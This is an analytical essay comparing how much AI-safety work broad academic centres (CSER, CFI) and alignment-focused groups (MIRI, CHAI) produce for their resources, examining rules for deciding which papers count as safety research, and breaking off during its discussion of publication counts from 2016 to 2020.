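# Comparing the AI safety yield of broad-mandate academic centres and alignment-focused organisations

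## The organisations and what yield means

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) are research centres at the University of Cambridge. CSER studies several threats to human survival, including artificial intelligence. CFI studies many aspects of AI, including safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, focus more narrowly on keeping very capable AI systems from acting against human interests.

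Donors, universities and job seekers in the field have reason to ask which kind of organisation does more for AI safety with its resources. A *broad-mandate centre* is an academic centre whose remit covers several subjects, possibly including AI safety. An *alignment-focused organisation* is one founded to make advanced AI systems act as intended, a goal known as alignment. The dispute is over their *AI safety yield*, which is the reduction in risk from AI that an organisation brings about per unit of money or staff time.

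### The Cambridge centres

The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up CSER in 2012, though its first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015. According to CSER's *About us*, the centre works on biological risks, environmental risks, AI, and the management of extreme technological risk. It produces papers, reports and books, and had held more than thirty expert workshops when the page was written. Its own examples show how wide its mandate is, since the one policy success it describes is a set of Vatican workshops that fed into the papal encyclical on climate change, and the workshop topics it names are all biological. On AI, CSER claims a part in establishing the field of long-term AI safety. It helped organise a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which led to an open letter from thousands of researchers, and launched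 CFI a year later.

CFI grew out of a proposal written at CSER but is a separate centre. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the founding announcement. Price and Zoubin Ghahramani were to lead from Cambridge, with branches at Oxford under Nick Bostrom, at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan and at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. The Leverhulme Trust funded the centre with £10 million, as the university reported in *The future of intelligence*. CFI's current remit, set out in the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research*, includes algorithmic transparency, automated warfare, consciousness, discrimination, democracy and the natural environment. CFI also teaches a master's programme, and its staff in 2026 include assistant professors of law and of social science.

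Cambridge launched that institute in November 2023 through a reorganisation that brought together CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *About* page. As of 2026, Sonja Amadae, a professor of international and global history, directs CSER. Rachel Adams is CFI's executive director and Stephen Cave is its academic director.

The centres' sizes are harder to establish. An undated CSER staff list, which gives Matthew Connelly rather than Amadae as director, includes at least seventeen full-time staff, counting administrators. The 2026 directory, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page, has 53 entries for all three centres, including some shared managers. It is not a reliable headcount, since it omits Alexandru Marcoci, who supervises a CSER post that the university advertised in April 2026 in *Research Assistant/Associate*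 (2026). That post runs to July 2029, so CSER is still hiring for posts that last several years.

### The alignment-focused organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment, so it has fitted the label "alignment-focused" only since then. For much of the next two decades its best-known product was technical research. Its main products now are a bestselling book, media appearances, and papers on how governments could stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. MIRI (2025) put its communications team at roughly seven full-time people, including Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate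 Soares, and its spending for the year at about $7.1 million.

Russell founded CHAI in 2016. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a profile for donors, gives its mission as ensuring that AI systems are "provably beneficial" for humans. CHAI aims to move the field away from machines that can pursue any objective they are given, because the more capable such a machine is, the more harm a badly stated objective does. Much of its research has therefore dealt with how a system could learn what people want, for instance by inferring it from their behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning). It mostly produces machine-learning papers. The profile lists Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel as leaders alongside other faculty, but it is undated, so it is weak evidence for who runs the centre in 2026.

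CHAI is a university centre like CSER and CFI, with professors who have other duties and students who graduate and leave. By 2020 it had people at Princeton and Cornell as well as Berkeley, and its size depends on who is counted. It has also overlapped with CFI from the start, since Russell led CFI's Berkeley branch in the same year that he founded CHAI. This makes his work from that period hard to credit to only one kind of organisation.

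### How MIRI changed

The common classification of MIRI and CHAI as technical safety organisations, and CSER and CFI as governance organisations, now fits badly, mostly because of MIRI. It fitted reasonably well in 2016, the first year all four existed. Technical safety is research on the design and understanding of AI systems, while governance work is research on the rules, institutions and strategy around them.

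The fullest account of the change is Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, written soon after he became chief executive. Bourgon says that from about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly tried to build communities around existential risk and clear thinking. In 2013 it turned to "agent foundations", mathematical work on what it would mean for an idealised agent to reason and decide well. From 2017 to 2020 it shifted its emphasis to a new, more engineering-heavy set of alignment projects. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years regrouping.

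In 2023 MIRI adopted three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, public communication in support of that agreement, and a portfolio of research. Bourgon expected the first two to rank above the third because MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and politicians had responded better to the argument about extinction than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and at a US Senate forum the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to, a judgement about yield from an insider with access to everything the research programme had produced.

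One dissenter at MIRI argued in the notes to the same document that research remained the organisation's comparative advantage in the medium and long term. The dissenter wanted more technical work to support regulation, such as work on safety standards, and expected more from persuading AI companies and building an academic consensus than from legislation over the following one to three years.

MIRI's position later became firmer. In the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba (2024) wrote that the objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of the most capable AI systems worldwide. MIRI (2024) reported that it began cutting its alignment research in late 2020. It called itself a "research nonprofit" in the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), but by the end of 2025 it described itself as a nonprofit that helps humanity make "smart and sober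 decisions" about smarter-than-human AI.

The dates of MIRI's changes in focus are not entirely clear. In November 2023, after MIRI had adopted its new strategy, Bourgon (2023) still told senators in his *Written statement* to the Senate forum that MIRI studied the technical challenges of making AI systems safe. The 2025 fundraising text gives technical research as the main focus from 2000 to about 2022, omitting both the original plan to speed up AI and the years of community building. Anyone who uses a single self-description to classify MIRI's past budgets as "technical" or "governance" will get some years wrong.

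MIRI's research now comes largely from its Technical Governance Team, which studies technical questions such as whether outsiders could monitor the computing power that goes into frontier AI, and how to verify what a chip is doing without the owner being able to tamper with the check. The team's best-known product is the draft treaty in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes to halt dangerous advances in capability while letting people keep using current, safe applications. The team also answers government consultations, and it took part in the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI in 2024 and 2025. One member spoke on verification to a scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), by mid-2026 the team had six new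 papers going to a workshop on technical AI governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The same notice introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary channel.

MIRI still does what it calls a small amount of alignment research. None of the six newest entries on its updates page in autumn 2026 is about alignment mathematics. They include a memo on Chinese statements about AI governance and an offer of a thousand free e-books. The "Research" heading in MIRI's budget now mostly covers governance.

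In 2026, MIRI and CSER both write about institutions and policy. They differ in how much of their effort goes to AI and in their goals. MIRI campaigns for a single outcome, a global halt, and CSER does not. Judging by its stated mission, CHAI is the only one of the four organisations that is still technical.

### From money to lower risk

Yield is effect divided by resources. The resources are the easy part, at least in principle. The effect sits at the far end of a chain: money pays for staff, staff produce outputs, other people use the outputs, some of those people decide something differently, and the different decisions lower the risk. An *output* is what the organisation itself makes, such as a paper. An *outcome* is what others do differently because of it. Written as a product, the chain looks like this:

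risk reduction per dollar = (staff per dollar) × (outputs per member of staff) × (uses per output) × (changed decisions per use) × (risk reduction per changed decision)

The middle terms cancel, so this is true by definition, but it does show where the uncertainty lies. If an evaluator knows the first two factors to within 20% and the last only to within a factor of a hundred, counting the papers more carefully will hardly improve the answer.

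MIRI's 2025 campaign shows how the evidence weakens between spending and safety. MIRI reports its own spending and staff numbers, and the outputs are public: the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the interviews and the draft treaty. Use by others can still be partly counted, since the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and the interviews drew millions of views. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking, but these remarks were private, and MIRI, which reported them, benefits from them. MIRI itself wrote that media coverage was not the end goal, that it seemed early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and that it remained to be seen how far the conversations would turn into action. There are no observations of whether the campaign made anyone safer.

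CSER's claims have about the same limit. It claims that workshops "fed into" an encyclical, which means they were used but doesn't establish what the text would have contained without them. The subject was also climate, so even a large effect would add nothing to AI safety yield.

The later links matter more because the earlier ones have value only through them. A paper lowers no risk if nobody reads it, or if many people read it but nobody acts on it. The final factor can also be negative. MIRI's founding plan is the clearest example. If the institute had been very productive at speeding up AI in 2001, each extra unit of output would have made things worse by the views it held in 2003. A reader made a similar complaint about MIRI's recent change of strategy in a comment under Bourgon's post. The reader thought MIRI would probably gain little political influence but would succeed in putting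 people off technical research. The reader offers no evidence, and MIRI's leadership plainly disagrees. But if the reader were right, better communications work would lower yield, and measuring outputs or audience could not reveal it.

Evaluators know all this but still count outputs because they can be counted. Doing so is defensible as long as nobody treats the count as the yield.

### Average, marginal and programme yield

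Different people need different measures of yield. A university or foundation reviewing a centre's past work wants the *average* yield, which is everything the centre achieved divided by everything it spent. Such a review is timely for CFI, which CSER describes as a ten-year centre, because ten years from its start in 2016 is 2026. A university will also count teaching and scholarship, which may be excellent but have no bearing on AI risk.

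A donor with money to give now needs the *marginal* yield, the extra effect of the next grant divided by the size of that grant. If E(R) is the effect an organisation achieves with resources R, and g is the grant, then

average yield = E(R) / R

marginal yield = (E(R + g) − E(R)) / g

Average and marginal yield can rank organisations in opposite orders. In an invented example, organisation A has spent $5 million and lowered risk by 10 units, an average of 2 units per million. Its best projects already have funding, so another million would lower risk by only 0.5 units. Organisation B has spent $1 million and lowered risk by 1 unit, half of A's average, but it has a good unfunded project, so another million would lower risk by 0.9 units. The next million is therefore better spent at B, even though A has the better record.

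MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserve before any fundraising. It then raised $3.4 million, and early in 2026 it received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Those sums total about $26 million, which would cover more than three years at MIRI's middle projection of $8 million for spending in 2026. MIRI aims for a reserve of at least two years. A further small gift might just lengthen the reserve, or it might let MIRI hire sooner. MIRI does say that the money will support new hires and more ambitious plans. The donor has to find out which effect a gift would have, and MIRI's history since 2000 will not help much with that.

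The past is also a weak guide when an organisation changes direction. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reply from MIRI's side conceded that its record was hard to draw on because the plans differed from anything it had tried before. The nearest precedent was the book, which had also been a first attempt. Under a forum post by Roko, a member of MIRI's communications staff said that the work of changing strategy was much of the reason 2024 had looked quiet from outside. A ratio of output to spending for that year would mostly reflect the change in strategy.

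Job seekers also ask a marginal question, but about their own staff time. The relevant comparison is between what they would do in the post and what the next-best applicant would have done, weighed against their other options. The value of a post also depends on the particular team rather than the organisation's average. The CSER post mentioned above is part of a project named Evidence Exchange, which matters far more to the post's value for AI safety than CSER's record in biology.

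The third kind of number is the yield of one *named programme*, and for a broad-mandate centre it is often the only fair one. The University of Cambridge's donor page, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, invites gifts to the centre (CSER) as a whole, so a donor who cares only about AI may be paying for work on pandemics. For the same reason, dividing CSER's AI results by its entire budget would make its AI researchers look expensive. Dividing MIRI's total effect by its total budget would combine a media campaign, a governance team and what remains of its alignment research, whose yields could be very different. Comparing MIRI's governance team with the people at CSER who work on AI would be fairer, but someone would have to decide which people and papers to count.

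## Deciding which work counts as AI safety

Comparing the AI work at CSER and MIRI requires an *inclusion rule*, a stated test for whether a piece of work counts as AI safety. The choice of rule affects the Cambridge centres most. Under a strict rule, CFI may have only a handful of papers to set against a £10 million grant, while a loose rule counts everything its staff have written about discrimination and democracy. The available rules classify work by its purpose, its subject, or its effect on the risk.

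### Motive, topic and contribution

The best-documented rule for classifying work by its motive comes from the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which Riedel and Deibel published in 2020 to help donors assess organisations by their research. TAI stands for transformative AI, AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A paper qualifies if its contents are "directly motivated by, and substantively inform, the challenge of ensuring good outcomes for TAI". It doesn't have to mention TAI, because some academics avoid the subject for the sake of appearances. The database excludes papers that would probably have been written without any concern about TAI.

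The best argument for this rule is that it finds work nobody else would have funded. Many papers are relevant to safety in some way. Riedel and Deibel give the example of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool an AI system. Companies and universities study these for reasons unrelated to TAI, so a donor worried about TAI has less cause to fund that research. The rule also keeps the workload manageable, which mattered to two people sorting more than 1,500 papers.

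Among its other conditions, the database requires that a work's intended audience be other researchers. This excludes popular books and articles unless they have substantial research content, as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* does. The condition matters a lot for MIRI, because its recent bestseller and media work probably don't count.

Under a topic rule, a paper counts as AI safety if its subject is on a list. Two readers can apply the rule to the same abstract and reach the same answer without guessing why the work was done. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested something close to this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used a language model to decide whether conference papers were mainly about AI safety or AI ethics, then had two people check 120 of its decisions. The two people agreed with each other on 111, and each agreed with the model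 about as often.

Keywords alone did much worse. On 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, their safety keywords caught 91% of the safety papers but had a false positive rate of 41%. People who disagree about what counts as safety would also choose different keywords. Roytburg and Miller put "AI governance" and "AI regulation" on the ethics list, and described safety to their language model as a set of technical challenges. Under those definitions, much of CSER's AI work would count as ethics. MIRI's draft treaty would probably count as a mixture, since "existential risk" is a safety keyword.

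The contribution rule counts any work that lowers the risk from AI, whatever its author intended. The best argument for the rule is that "yield" means work that lowers this risk. A method for detecting a model's mistakes works equally well whether an engineer developed it only to sell more software or a philosopher developed it out of worry about AI.

An evaluator can apply the contribution rule only after working out what lowers the risk, which is most of what the comparison was supposed to establish. The evaluator also has to subtract harmful work from the total, not just leave it out. Suppose one organisation writes a helpful paper, and another writes an equally helpful paper plus one that does the same amount of harm. If the evaluator counts only work that lowers risk, both organisations score one, even though the second has not lowered risk overall.

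### Branding and the motive rule

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, criticised the motive rule in the comments under Riedel and Deibel's announcement. His first example was a pair of papers from the same year, both with Dan Hendrycks as first author. The database included *AugMix*, which had co-authors from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It left out Hendrycks's paper on common corruptions and perturbations, which had four times as many citations and no DeepMind co-authors. Steinhardt acknowledged that he was biased because he worked with some of the people the database had missed.

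Riedel answered that the database leaned towards organisations with a declared interest in safety because those organisations replied to his emails with lists of papers. He also thought Hendrycks's work was borderline, since it would probably have been written even if nobody had worried about TAI. Steinhardt replied that most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers in the database would also fail that test. He thought evaluators who look at motives instead of results end up guessing the motives from branding.

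Steinhardt's main example was neural-network verification, which means proving mathematically that a network will stay within stated limits for every input in some range, rather than testing a sample of inputs. People worried about TAI, including some at MIRI, had long thought this could help. Steinhardt imagined a small group at MIRI writing papers on verification that other academics ignored, and he expected that the database would include those papers. In reality, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter wrote an early paper that showed a promising approach, Aditi Raghunathan and her colleagues wrote another, and many other researchers then took up the subject. This seems better for safety than a few neglected papers at MIRI, but it makes the early papers look like ordinary machine learning, so they might be left out of the database.

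So either the hypothetical MIRI papers don't belong in the database, or the rule for inclusion depends on something other than how much a paper helps. Riedel took the first option. He agreed that he might well have included the MIRI papers, partly because MIRI would have spelled out the connection to TAI, and he accepted that this could amount to tricking a non-expert into seeing a connection that wasn't there. He said he would lean heavily towards removing any papers from CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind that had been included on inconsistent grounds.

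Steinhardt also suggested admitting early work that opened up a productive line of research. Riedel liked the idea but couldn't carry it out because, as a layman, he couldn't tell from the abstracts of the two verification papers that they were important. The database was a side project, and he asked for experts to help.

Riedel clarified that by "motivation" he meant whether a topic is unusually likely to lead to results for TAI safety later on, not whether the author is altruistic. This changes the rule more than he seems to have intended, because it requires a forecast of the paper's contribution. A person who can't judge contributions can't make that forecast reliably, though they can check whether the introduction mentions TAI.

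Steinhardt's objection therefore seems right about how the rule works in practice, though Riedel had good practical reasons for using it. The rule is biased towards authors who can write openly about TAI, rather than simply towards alignment-focused organisations over broad-mandate centres. MIRI's staff can do so freely, while a CHAI student submitting to a machine-learning conference has to consider how reviewers will react.

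### The case for a wide definition

The choice of rule reflects an older dispute about whether "near-term" problems, such as biased algorithms, belong with "long-term" ones, such as the loss of control over very capable systems. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of CFI and CSER, argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that splitting the debate into two camps was a mistake and that the connections between them deserved more attention.

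In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) criticised the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They found that people used them to cover four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A problem can be near-term in one of these respects and long-term in another. Today's algorithms, for example, could entrench an inequality that lasts for generations. An evaluator who counts only work on advanced AI would exclude a paper on that subject, even if the harm were large and irreversible.

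The labels also led people to argue past each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni criticised Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was over how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now. They placed CFI's research across a wide range of both capabilities and time horizons, so labelling the whole centre "near-term" would be wrong.

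Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further still in *What Is AI Safety?*, defining the field as all research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from the development and deployment of AI. This definition, which they call the Safety Conception, covers bias, privacy, misinformation and concentrated economic power as well as terrorism and runaway AI agents. They think that many safety researchers would accept the definition if they saw it, but that in practice these researchers treat research on bias as marginal.

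Harding and Kirk-Giannini's reasons are mostly practical. The boundaries of a field affect what its members read, whom they work with, and which people politicians treat as experts. If a boundary is arbitrary, good ways of reducing harm may be neglected merely because of their label. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each effort on its merits. But this argument is about how a field should organise itself, and it is much less help to a donor comparing organisations. CFI's work on discrimination and MIRI's work on chip verification would both count as AI safety, and the donor would still have to find out which did more good. The words "aimed at" also reintroduce motive, though a broader one than concern about TAI.

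Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, see three drawbacks in tying AI safety to existential risk. It can exclude researchers who approach safety from other directions and mislead the public about what the field does. It may also lead people who don't believe the predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures in general.

To find out what the field does, they searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and followed references from 11 influential papers. They screened 2,783 papers and kept 383. The largest of the eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, meaning systems that perform badly on messy or unusual data. The few papers that directly discussed existential risk were in the smallest group.

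This shows that plenty of engineers work on making AI reliable, but some of the breadth comes from the search method. One of the three safety-related search terms was "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary machine learning. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the search left out online forums and most preprints, where people worried about existential risk often publish first. Their own screening also tested for motive, since they dropped any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms.

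### The case for a narrow definition

A donor who wants to prevent catastrophe has reason to prefer a narrow rule for what counts as AI safety. If every attempt to reduce an AI harm counts equally, the organisation with the most such papers will rank highest. CFI could then gain a large lead over MIRI with papers whose authors never meant them to help prevent catastrophe.

Another argument for prioritising extreme risks is that companies have less incentive to reduce them. A company that sells dangerous self-driving cars loses customers and faces lawsuits, so it has good reasons to fix them, but nobody could sue after human extinction. Work on extreme risk is therefore more likely to go undone without charitable money, and the next grant should achieve more there. The argument is weaker when extreme risks are compared with harms such as discrimination, because the people affected are often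 not the company's customers.

Another complaint, sometimes made by engineers, is that calls for justice or inclusion can be hard to turn into changes in a model's design or training, so the recommendations may never affect the system. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. It might count against particular ethics papers, but it can't count against all of them, and plenty of papers about superintelligence are no easier to implement.

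By 2021 some funders of this work were also discussing a more suspicious idea, that near-term AI ethics can work like "greenwashing", in which a polluting company advertises its environmental virtues. An AI company asked about the danger of extinction might reply that it takes AI ethics very seriously and therefore works on privacy. If companies often use this effective way of changing the subject, more research on near-term ethics could even make the extinction risk worse.

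I would not give this accusation much weight in an inclusion rule. It began as speculation, and it is about how companies use research, which an ethicist at CFI does not control. Companies can misuse alignment research in the same way. Critics of existential-risk work make the opposite accusation, that speculation about future catastrophe takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Both sides think the other is a distraction, and an evaluator cannot use either claim to determine what a given paper does.

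Of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions, extremity seems to be the one that matters to a donor focused on catastrophe. Such a donor can count a study of today's systems as AI safety if it bears on very large harms, and exclude a study of a distant but minor problem. A university reviewing CFI's ten years of work has no reason to use the same rule.

### How separate the two literatures are

If safety and ethics were separate fields, either a wide or a narrow definition of AI safety would be easy to apply. To measure the gap between the fields, Roytburg and Miller narrowed 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 on safety or ethics, and labelled each by its keywords. About 45% were purely safety, 46% purely ethics and 9.5% mixed.

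Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one side. To check that this was not an accident of the network's shape, they shuffled the labels at random and, in a separate test, rewired the links between authors. The real network was significantly more divided than the random ones. They could connect 16.9% of pairs with one author on each side in five steps through shared co-authors, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

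These numbers support a real divide, but a less dramatic one than the "schism" Roytburg and Miller describe. Ethics researchers are even harder to connect with each other, with only 15.0% of those pairs linked within five steps, so part of the distance comes from how scattered ethics researchers are. By seven steps, the extra gap between the two sides is no longer statistically significant.

The 83.1% figure also needs careful interpretation, because more than half of the authors in that network have written on both sides. The calculation presumably leaves these authors out or assigns each of them to one side, since it is hard to see how so few links could cross the divide if links to them counted as crossing it.

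The study also provides little information about these four organisations. It covers conferences, most of them technical, and leaves out journals, policy reports and preprints, so it would have missed much of what CSER and MIRI produce. It does show that a topic rule can easily sort most conference papers, because nine in ten use the vocabulary of only one side, but the rule works much less well on people.

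### Sorting people instead of papers

Reading hundreds of papers takes a long time, so an evaluator may prefer to classify the staff instead. Nuño Sempere did this for CSER in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (NunoSempere, 2021). Longtermists give great moral weight to how the distant future goes. He skimmed the past research of the people listed on CSER's website and judged about 5 researchers to be aligned, about 4 uncertain, and about 14 "unaligned or unproductive". There were also 6 support staff.

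On those figures, 22% of the 23 researchers were aligned, or 39% if all the uncertain ones are counted. Multiplying CSER's budget by either percentage wouldn't give its spending on AI safety, because he sorted researchers by whether their work seemed valuable for the long-term future. A CSER biologist working on engineered pandemics could count as aligned, and a productive researcher on algorithmic fairness could count as unaligned. The last category also combines people who work on the wrong subject with people who don't produce much, and a donor would want to treat those groups very differently.

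NunoSempere marked the CSER section as an "unmitigated inside view". He later explained that he hadn't averaged his view with that of CSER's leaders, though he probably should have, since they presumably thought the centre was valuable and knew more about it than he did. He included commenters' complaint that the assessment was "almost unfairly subjective". He also advised against using the evaluations as they stood for real decisions, and said that two similar posts of his had contained significant errors. Before he started, a colleague had told him there was something "weird" about CSER, which may well have biased him.

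No commenter under the post claims to be replying for CSER. David Denkenberger, whose group studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, disputed the estimates for his organisation, and NunoSempere found an error and changed part of his model. The verdict on CSER never went through that kind of correction. It is one person's quick impression from five years ago, and CSER's staff have changed since.

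A better-informed judge would still have run into a problem with sorting people. Roytburg and Miller's data show it well. Only 9.5% of their papers were mixed, but 51% of the authors with two or more papers were. Among authors with a single paper, the share works out at about 9%, almost the same as for papers. People look more mixed the more they write, because a single paper from the other side is enough to change the label. If each of a researcher's papers has a 10% chance of straying, the chance that at least one of ten papers does so is

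1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Whether a researcher counts as an AI safety researcher depends heavily on where the evaluator sets the cutoff. A hypothetical centre has 3 researchers who specialise in AI safety and 7 who do not, and each writes 5 papers. Each specialist writes 4 papers on safety, and each of the others writes 1.

| | On AI safety | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who specialise in it | 3 | 10 | 30% |
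| Papers by the specialists | 12 | 15 | 80% |
| Papers by the others | 7 | 35 | 20% |
| All papers | 19 | 50 | 38% |

An evaluator who sorts people and then counts only the specialists' papers misses 7 of the 19 safety papers and wrongly includes 3 papers on other subjects. Mixing the methods by dividing all 19 safety papers by the 3 specialists is worse, because it gives more than 6 papers each when the specialists wrote only 4 safety papers each. The rule that decides which papers to count should also decide whose time to count.

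Papers are a better unit than people for judging what a broad-mandate centre has already done. Sorting people is useful to a donor paying for a post, who cares about what its holder will do next and may learn more about that from a conversation than from the person's past papers.

### Safety work that mainly improves capabilities

The doubts so far have mostly been about the Cambridge centres. A fair comparison has to apply the same test to the alignment-focused organisations, because some technical work described as safety research mainly makes AI more capable.

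Ren and colleagues named this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They compared language models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general capability and found that many of the safety scores rose with capability. A laboratory could therefore train a bigger model and report its higher safety score as progress on safety. The models in that study are now old, so its exact results may not hold for today's benchmarks, but it is still worth asking of any technical paper whether the improvement would have come anyway as models got better.

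Methods raise the same difficulty as tests. One of the representative papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh selected deals with training language models on human feedback so that they follow instructions. They class it as work on keeping systems under control, and it is. But a model that follows instructions is also a much better product, and better products bring in money for building more capable models. The net effect of such a paper is

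effect on risk = risk removed by better control − risk added by faster progress

Nobody has measured either term well. The motive rule leaves out the second term, even though a sincere author may still speed up AI development. CHAI's research into how machines can learn what people want could also do this, since a company that wants to sell an assistant must solve the same problem.

CHAI also publishes work with no particular connection to extreme risk, as is normal for a university centre whose professors and students have wide interests. In the exchange with Steinhardt, Riedel grouped it with OpenAI and DeepMind as organisations that describe themselves as partly focused on safety but do a lot of other research. An evaluator who goes through CSER's list paper by paper should therefore do the same with CHAI's. Accepting the whole list would give CHAI an advantage simply for having a mission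 statement about AI.

### Six papers under the three rules

Applying the rules to six real papers shows how much the choice of rule matters. I picked the papers to cover different kinds of work, so they don't indicate how many such papers each organisation produces.

CSER researchers helped write *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, which proposes ways for outsiders to check AI developers' claims about their systems. CSER researchers also contributed to *Future Proof* (2021), by Toby Ord and colleagues, which advises the British government on extreme risks. It covers biological threats as well as AI, and its recommendations include keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons.

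For CFI, the ethics paper is Prunkl and Whittlestone's, since Whittlestone worked there. The technical paper is Matthew Crosby and colleagues' *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (2020), which tests artificial agents on tasks adapted from research on animal intelligence.

CHAI's entry is *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others. It treats a person and a robot as partners in a game where both want the same outcome but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it. MIRI's entry is *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, a philosophy paper on how to choose rationally when someone can predict your choice.

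The table gives two versions of the topic rule. The wide version includes work on any harm from AI, and the narrow version includes only work mainly about AI much more capable than today's, or about making such AI do what people want.

| Paper | Motive | Wide topic | Narrow topic | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSER: *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* | Unclear | Yes | No | Plausible, if developers adopt its proposals |
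| CSER: *Future Proof* | No | In part | No | Plausible, if the government acts on the AI advice |
| CFI: *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* | Yes | Yes | No | Small and indirect |
| CFI: *The Animal-AI Testbed* | No | Yes | No | Could go either way |
| CHAI: *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Plausible, if it works on real systems |
| MIRI: *Cheating Death in Damascus* | Yes | No | No | Doubtful |

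*Future Proof* fails on motive because there would have been reason to write about pandemics and government planning even without any worry about TAI. It might also fail the database's audience test because it addresses officials. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* passes on motive, perhaps surprisingly for an ethics paper, since the dispute it tries to settle exists only because some people worry about very advanced AI.

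The Animal-AI paper passes the wide topic test because Harding and Kirk-Giannini include the measurement of AI capabilities in safety research. Its contribution to safety is hard to judge, because better capability tests can warn people about what a system can do but can also give developers a target.

Judgments about what counts as AI safety vary most for MIRI's paper. Riedel and Deibel include it because their rule generally admits the foundations of decision theory for advanced AI. But a reader who knew nothing about MIRI would take it for ordinary philosophy. Roytburg and Miller's published keywords include no decision theory terms, so their filter would probably miss it. I marked its contribution as doubtful because the route from the philosophy of choice to a safer AI system is long, and MIRI has since lost much of its hope for technical solutions. Someone who thinks agent foundations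 were the right approach would disagree with that rating.

CHAI's paper is the only one that passes all the tests, though its contribution is only plausible. Whether the other five count depends on the rule. Under the motive rule, both Berkeley papers pass, along with one or two of the four from Cambridge. Under the wide topic rule, three Cambridge papers and part of the fourth pass, but only one from Berkeley. The narrow topic rule excludes all four Cambridge papers and MIRI's.

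An evaluator can handle this without choosing one rule and defending it to the end. Riedel and Deibel tagged their borderline papers so that someone could reconsider them, and the same idea works across several rules. Let *c* be the number of an organisation's papers that pass every reasonable rule, and *b* the number that pass only some. Then organisation A stays ahead of organisation B on the count, whichever rule the reader prefers, as long as

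c(A) > c(B) + b(B)

Suppose A has 30 papers that count as AI safety under every rule, and B has 20, plus another 8 that count under only some rules. B can reach 28 at most, so A is ahead under any of the rules and there is no need to keep arguing about definitions. If B has 15 disputed papers instead, it could reach 35, and the two sides have to argue about which of those 15 count.

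## Counting publications and dividing by cost

Once an evaluator has chosen an inclusion rule, the quickest way to compare organisations is to count the papers that pass it and divide each organisation's spending by its number of papers. Riedel and Deibel's database is the most detailed count that covers all four organisations. It stops in 2020, when MIRI was still mainly a technical research group, so its results are out of date, but its method is still worth knowing because later counts run into the same problems.

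### The count for 2016 to 2020

Riedel and Deibel tried for near-complete coverage only of formal research produced since 2016 by 17 organisations with some focus on TAI safety. This included about 360 journal articles, conference papers, books, white papers and manuscripts written for review. Their database held roughly 570 other items, including blog posts, older papers and work from other places, but they left these out of their totals because they had collected them less thoroughly.

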